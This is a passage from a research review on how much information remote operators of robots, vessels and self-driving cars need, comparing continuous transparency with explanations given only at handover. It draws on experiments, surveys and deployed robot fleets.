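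A recent theory makes a more general case for adapting detail. In *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI*, Margondai and Mouloua (2026) propose that processing explanations uses up mental resources and weakens people's sense of control over a decision, which they call autonomy. In their model, the average rate at which autonomy grows or shrinks depends on the amount of information, I:

rate = μ₀ − βI − γI²

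Here μ₀ is the rate of growth with no information, and β and γ set how quickly information reduces that rate. With made-up values of μ₀ = 6, β = 1 and γ = 1, autonomy grows when I is below 2 and shrinks when I is above 2. The best policy in the model gives information while people have resources to spare and withholds it once they are depleted.

In simulations, this policy did better than always giving the most or the least information. But the simulations had no human participants and were based on the assumption that information improves decisions up to a point and then makes them worse, so they did not test whether this is true of robot operators.

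The theory also conflicts with some results from the armour game. In the model fitted to the players' behaviour, players with high workload were more likely to recover with the middle level of detail than with the lowest, perhaps because too little information confused them. Similarly, the ship navigators could follow the system's reasoning in busy traffic when the display explained it.

A rule that withholds information from depleted operators could be dangerous during a takeover, when operators are most likely to be overloaded and most need to know what has gone wrong. A designer could reduce this risk by letting the estimate control only optional detail. The software might then leave out the history of failed grasps for a busy operator, but would always show that the tray is hanging over the edge.

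## How far do these results apply to remotely supervised robots?

The driving results apply only partly to remotely supervised robots, because a driver who looks up from a tablet sees the road whatever the car's display shows, while a remote operator sees only what the console provides. The differences between the two settings do not all favour the same design.

| Difference | Driver | Remote robot operator | Design it favours |
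|---|---|---|---|
| Felt motion | Feels braking, swerving and bumps | Feels nothing unless the console adds vibration | Continuous transparency |
| Field of view | Windscreen and mirrors | Camera pictures | Continuous transparency |
| Delay | None | Pictures and commands both arrive late | Neither clearly |
| Number of machines | One | Often many | Handover-only delivery |
| Stopping to wait | Dangerous in a motorway lane | Safe for many robots | Handover-only delivery |

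### The driver's seat and the console

Motion can alert a driver who isn't looking. In about half of the Iowa experiment's silent failures, drivers looked up after the car jerked back into its lane. A remote operator busy with another robot would miss a similar jolt. Vibration can replace some of this information. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, touch feedback raised self-rated awareness without adding to workload. People also reported lower awareness and more workload when monitoring aircraft than ground vehicles, so results from one kind of robot may not apply to another.

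In some of the driving experiments, participants sat in a stationary car or watched videos. Like remote operators, they felt no real motion, so those results are more relevant to remote supervision.

The alert-only groups in the driving experiments could check the road at any time. A remote operator who gets information only at handover might have just a small camera picture, so those experiments may understate how much a continuous display would help someone supervising a single robot. With 20 robots, however, a continuous display may help less, because the operator would rarely have looked recently at the one handing over control.

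Delay mainly affects steering. Suppose video takes 0.2 seconds to reach the operator and a command takes 0.2 seconds to reach the robot. A delivery robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 60 centimetres in that time, in addition to the distance it covers while the operator reacts. Delays this short matter little when the operator needs seconds to read a message. Operators can also avoid most of the problem by giving an instruction, such as "lower the tray", that the robot carries out by itself.

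### When a robot can stop and wait

If the stockroom robot stops with an empty gripper, the operator can spend a minute reading about the failure and lose only a minute of the robot's time. If 20 such robots each ask for help once an hour, a continuous display saves the operator 46 seconds of reading per hour, based on the earlier model's average of 2.3 seconds per request. To save that time, the operator has to keep checking all 20 robots for the whole hour.

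There is therefore much less reason for continuous transparency when a robot announces its failures and then waits. Waiting does not help with silent failures, because a robot does not stop for a problem it has not detected. A continuous display may also let the operator prevent a failure, as in the stockroom example.

A humanoid often can't wait for help as safely as an arm bolted to the floor. Cutting the power may be a safe way to stop the arm, but it could make a two-legged robot fall, because the robot stays upright by constantly adjusting its joints. It can stand still only while its balance control works and its battery lasts, and a fault in either may be the reason it needs help. Holding a load also heats the motors and makes balancing harder, so a robot halfway through lifting a patient can't just pause for a minute. These points are based on how such robots stand and lift, not on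 experiments with operators.

A rough calculation shows when a continuous display would help such a robot. The simulation in *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* assumes that a remote operator takes 40 to 90 seconds to resolve a failure, based on the researchers' earlier user study. The calculation also assumes that these times are evenly spread and that a continuous display saves 8 seconds on each failure.

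| How long the robot can safely hold on | Resolved in time, handover-only | Resolved in time, 8 seconds saved |
|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 0% | 0% |
| 60 s | 40% | 56% |
| 80 s | 80% | 96% |
| 120 s | 100% | 100% |

The display makes a difference only at 60 and 80 seconds. A robot that can wait only 30 seconds needs a way to make itself safe, such as putting down its load or kneeling. Showing the operator how much time is left would also help in either design.

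#### When stopping is the wrong response

Stopping can be dangerous even when the machine itself works perfectly. *Foundation models on the bridge* tests software that chooses a cautious manoeuvre for an autonomous vessel while a remote operator prepares to take over. At least 11 people judged the possible manoeuvres in each of 40 harbour scenes, which contained hazards such as a fire, a person overboard or a flag marking divers. In 45 percent of the scenes, at least 60 percent of the judges considered it acceptable to hold position. (The researchers chose hazardous scenes, so stopping would probably be acceptable more often in ordinary traffic.)

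The researchers simulated the vessel's movement over the next minute in ten fire scenes. The software's choices moved it an average of 3.5 metres further from the fire, ranging from 0.9 metres closer to 19.5 metres further away. Holding position left the distance unchanged.

Vessels need such manoeuvres because takeovers are slow. The same paper cites an experiment in which takeovers of highly automated inland vessels could take more than 20 seconds even in simplified situations. A survey about conventional merchant ships put the time to respond and regain awareness at several minutes, including the walk to the controls. A draft code from the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations shipping agency, would require a vessel outside its designed operating conditions to enter a predefined fallback state and notify the operator, who must be able to override it immediately.

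### What the robot experiments add

No published experiment appears to compare continuous transparency with handover-only delivery on a humanoid, or on any robot controlled by a foundation model, a large AI model that can be adapted to many tasks. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on connected humanoids, concludes that how to ensure timely human intervention across a fleet "remains unclear". It points out that one method for directing operators' attention to the robots that most need it assumes people can switch between robots instantly and ignores network delays.

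Studies of other remotely supervised machines provide indirect evidence.

#### Do operators want the robot to ask?

After the tunnel experiment, Jiang and colleagues asked participants how help should begin. Most preferred that the robot ask for it (p = 0.0018), and the test statistic suggests 16 or 17 of the 27 did. The researchers describe the preference as stronger among novices, but expertise had no significant effect. With only five experienced participants, the study could easily have missed an effect.

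The robot in the experiment never asked for help, so participants were judging an idea they had not tried. Their answers also aren't evidence for handover-only delivery in particular, because a continuous display can include a request for help.

The results of people's interventions are better evidence for having supervisors wait until the robot asks for help. Jiang and colleagues simulated the rest of each mission after a person stepped in and measured how much of the tunnel the robot explored. Interventions by intermediate and experienced users led to significantly more exploration than leaving the robot alone, but novices' interventions did not. Novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, about the same as experienced users (6.8) and well above intermediate users (4.2), though only 19 people gave a rating. A continuous display might encourage confident novices to interrupt a robot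 that would have managed by itself.

One of the four missions also contained something close to a silent failure. Late in the run, the robot chose a long tunnel it had already explored instead of a shorter, unexplored one. The map displayed its planned path throughout, but only a few participants noticed and corrected the mistake. This is weaker evidence against continuous displays than it seems, because each run ended when the participant intervened, so anyone who had intervened earlier never saw the mistake.

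#### Remote and on-site helpers

The nursing-robot experiment compared two ways of choosing which operator should help the robot, and each operator's display stayed the same throughout. Twenty people worked in pairs, with one person sitting at a screen with two camera views and command buttons and the other standing near the robot wearing an augmented-reality headset. Both solved Sudoku puzzles while the robot collected medicines, and the researchers staged failures such as a missed grasp or a hidden package. The robot assigned each failure either at random or by estimating who was better able to deal with it and less busy.

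| Share of failures resolved within the time limit | Random assignment | Assignment by ability and workload |
|---|---|---|
| Remote operator | 40.5% | 55% |
| On-site operator | 99.2% | 100% |

Some of this gap is unrelated to awareness, because one of the five kinds of failure involved an object too large for the gripper, which only the on-site operator could move. If all five kinds were equally common, random assignment would give the remote operator an impossible job 20 percent of the time, limiting remote success to 80 percent. That is still about twice the actual figure. Slower controls, a poorer view or the time needed to understand the problem could explain the rest, but the experiment did not separate their effects.

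Assigning failures by ability and workload cut the robot's average total wait for a solution from 313 to 258 seconds, without slowing work on the puzzles. The choice of helper may therefore matter as much as the choice of display. An on-site helper also needs less information from the display, because they can look at the robot directly.

The robot has one arm and a wheeled base, although the researchers call it a humanoid. It doesn't have to balance on two legs, so the experiment provides little evidence about robots that do.

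#### Five handovers at sea

The tests of the vessel software also included five handovers run from a control centre on land. In each session, the experimenters raised an alert by hand near a flag marking divers. The software chose a path and displayed it with a short explanation, which took about 30 seconds. The operator then took over with a joystick and docked the vessel.

Operators needed a constant, explicit indication of who was in control. Switching between the map and the camera divided their attention, so they asked for the hazard, its distance and the vessel's path to appear on the camera view. They preferred short phrases to dense text and wanted to know when the system had last detected the hazard.

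These requests fit a console that combines the two designs, always showing the current control mode and adding a brief explanation at handover. But the study tested only one display in one scenario, so it cannot show that such a console would improve takeovers.

#### Interviews and a click test for remote driving

Wolf, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles*, asked nine experts to imagine supervising a fleet of self-driving cars. Five considered remote driving, in which the operator steers, and four considered remote assistance, in which the car carries out the operator's instructions, such as points to drive through. The experts rated 57 kinds of information at each stage, from 0 (irrelevant) to 2 (necessary).

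| Information | Car drives itself | Handover to the operator | Operator in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation, remote driving | 0.80 | 1.40 | 0.60 |
| Explanation, remote assistance | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Confidence score, remote driving | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.40 |
| Predicted path, remote driving | 0.40 | 1.20 | 2.00 |
| Camera video, remote driving | 0.80 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Camera video, remote assistance | 1.25 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

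The remote-driving experts considered explanations most useful at the handover, which favours handover-only delivery. The remote-assistance experts rated explanations low at every stage. But each group had only four or five people, so one person's opinion could change an average considerably.

Wolf and colleagues then tested two displays online with 36 people, who clicked on photographs to guide a car about 50 metres along a street. One display always showed everything. The other showed less while the car drove itself and switched to the full version when the car needed help. This test comes closest to comparing the two designs for a remote vehicle.

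People finished faster with the display that changed, taking a median of 41 seconds compared with 62 for the full display, and rated it easier to use. But everyone used the full display first and then repeated the same street with the changing one, so practice could explain the whole difference. A third of the participants noticed no difference between the displays.

The reduced display hid items such as the gear, the steering angle and markings on obstacles, but kept the car's predicted path. Neither version showed the car's reasoning or its confidence. Even without the practice effect, the test would therefore be weak evidence on whether to withhold reasoning until the handover.

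### What operators see in working centres

According to *Attune*, operators in mature deployments either monitor camera feeds continuously or respond to alerts. Companies reveal much less about what operators see on the screen at each stage. Wolf and colleagues report that the robotaxi developers Cruise (now closed), Motional and Zoox have shown displays with a simplified map of the road and nearby objects beside several video streams. Motional's map also includes traffic lights. None of the three has published its full interface, probably for competitive reasons.

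The experts in the same study said that in a typical call, the car detects a problem and notifies the operator while it moves to a safe state, and the operator then connects and assesses the situation. One expert said remote operation is profitable only if operators use their waiting time for other tasks, such as monitoring the fleet. This suggests many operators know little about a particular car before a call, but it doesn't establish what any company's console shows.

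A research fleet is better documented. *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how two people supervise 12 robots controlled by foundation models. One walks among the robots and presses a key on a portable keyboard when a robot needs help. The other stays at a remote station, where a web page shows live pictures from individual robots. When a call comes, the system notifies this operator and sends the robot's camera feed to their virtual-reality headset. The robot discards its remaining planned movements and waits until the headset link is working.

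| Setting | What the sources document | What one can only infer |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi assistance | A simplified map and several video streams | Operators see little of a car before it calls |
| Seoul delivery robots | Status reports to an operations centre, with more than 20 robots per operator | Operators open a robot's cameras mainly when its status suggests a problem |
| Twelve-robot research fleet | Live pictures beforehand, then a notification and the robot's camera feed in a headset | The remote operator works out the cause mainly from the picture |

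The research fleet uses both designs. The on-site operator watches continuously, and the remote operator gets most of the information about a robot at the handover. Zhai and colleagues argue that this division avoids the drawbacks of switching between tasks, but they report no measure of the remote operator's awareness.

Software can also call the remote operator. Zhai and colleagues trained a model to predict when a robot needs help, using the moments when the on-site operator pressed the key. Continuous supervision of the fleet therefore provides training data for the alarm that a handover-only design needs, although the alarm may also miss the kinds of problem that the on-site operator missed.

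The model outputs only a yes or no, without a reason. That could slow an operator who has not been watching. In field trials of semi-autonomous vehicles in 2004, remote operators took about 29 seconds to understand the situation when the vehicle reported that its plan had failed, but 162 seconds when it could not specify the problem.

### How rising reliability changes the choice

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduces a Google DeepMind model that reached 96 percent success on a car-parts task on Mercedes-Benz production lines. A humanoid called Apollo 2 picked metal brackets out of bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them, according to the Chinese news report *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网, 2026). The trial was a proof of concept, and Google DeepMind has not disclosed how many attempts it included or how long each took.

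Success rates vary widely between tasks. The table adds three results from another Chinese report, 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), and converts each percentage into the average number of attempts per failure.

| Task | Success rate | Attempts per failure |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting car parts | 96% | 25 |
| Closing a toolbox lid | 93% | 14 |
| Moving a hanging mug to a table | 75% | 4 |
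| Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan | 52% | 2 |

A robot that fails every second attempt needs almost constant watching, so a continuous display would be useful. The same robot might need only a handover message when sorting car parts.

The number of robots matters too. Suppose each robot makes one attempt every 30 seconds, every failure needs help, and each takeover lasts a minute. At a 96 percent success rate, 20 robots would produce 96 failures an hour, more than one operator could handle even without watching any displays. At 99.6 percent, they would produce about 10. The operator would then have about 50 minutes an hour free to monitor the robots, but each robot would fail only about once every two hours, and the automation conundrum predicts that the operator would watch less closely as a result.

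Rising reliability therefore favours handover-only delivery for failures that a robot detects, as long as the robot can wait safely. The 96 percent figure does not separate the failures the robot detected from those it missed. Engineers may find it easier to fix failures that a robot announces, so the share of silent failures may grow as reliability rises. If a robot has 36 announced and 4 silent failures in every 1,000 attempts, and an upgrade cuts these to 4 and 2, silent failures rise from a tenth of the total to a third.

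An operator watching a screen is unlikely to catch two silent failures in 1,000 attempts. An independent check would be more reliable. On the car-parts line, for example, a scale under each container could detect a missing bracket and alert the operator, even if the robot had recorded a success.
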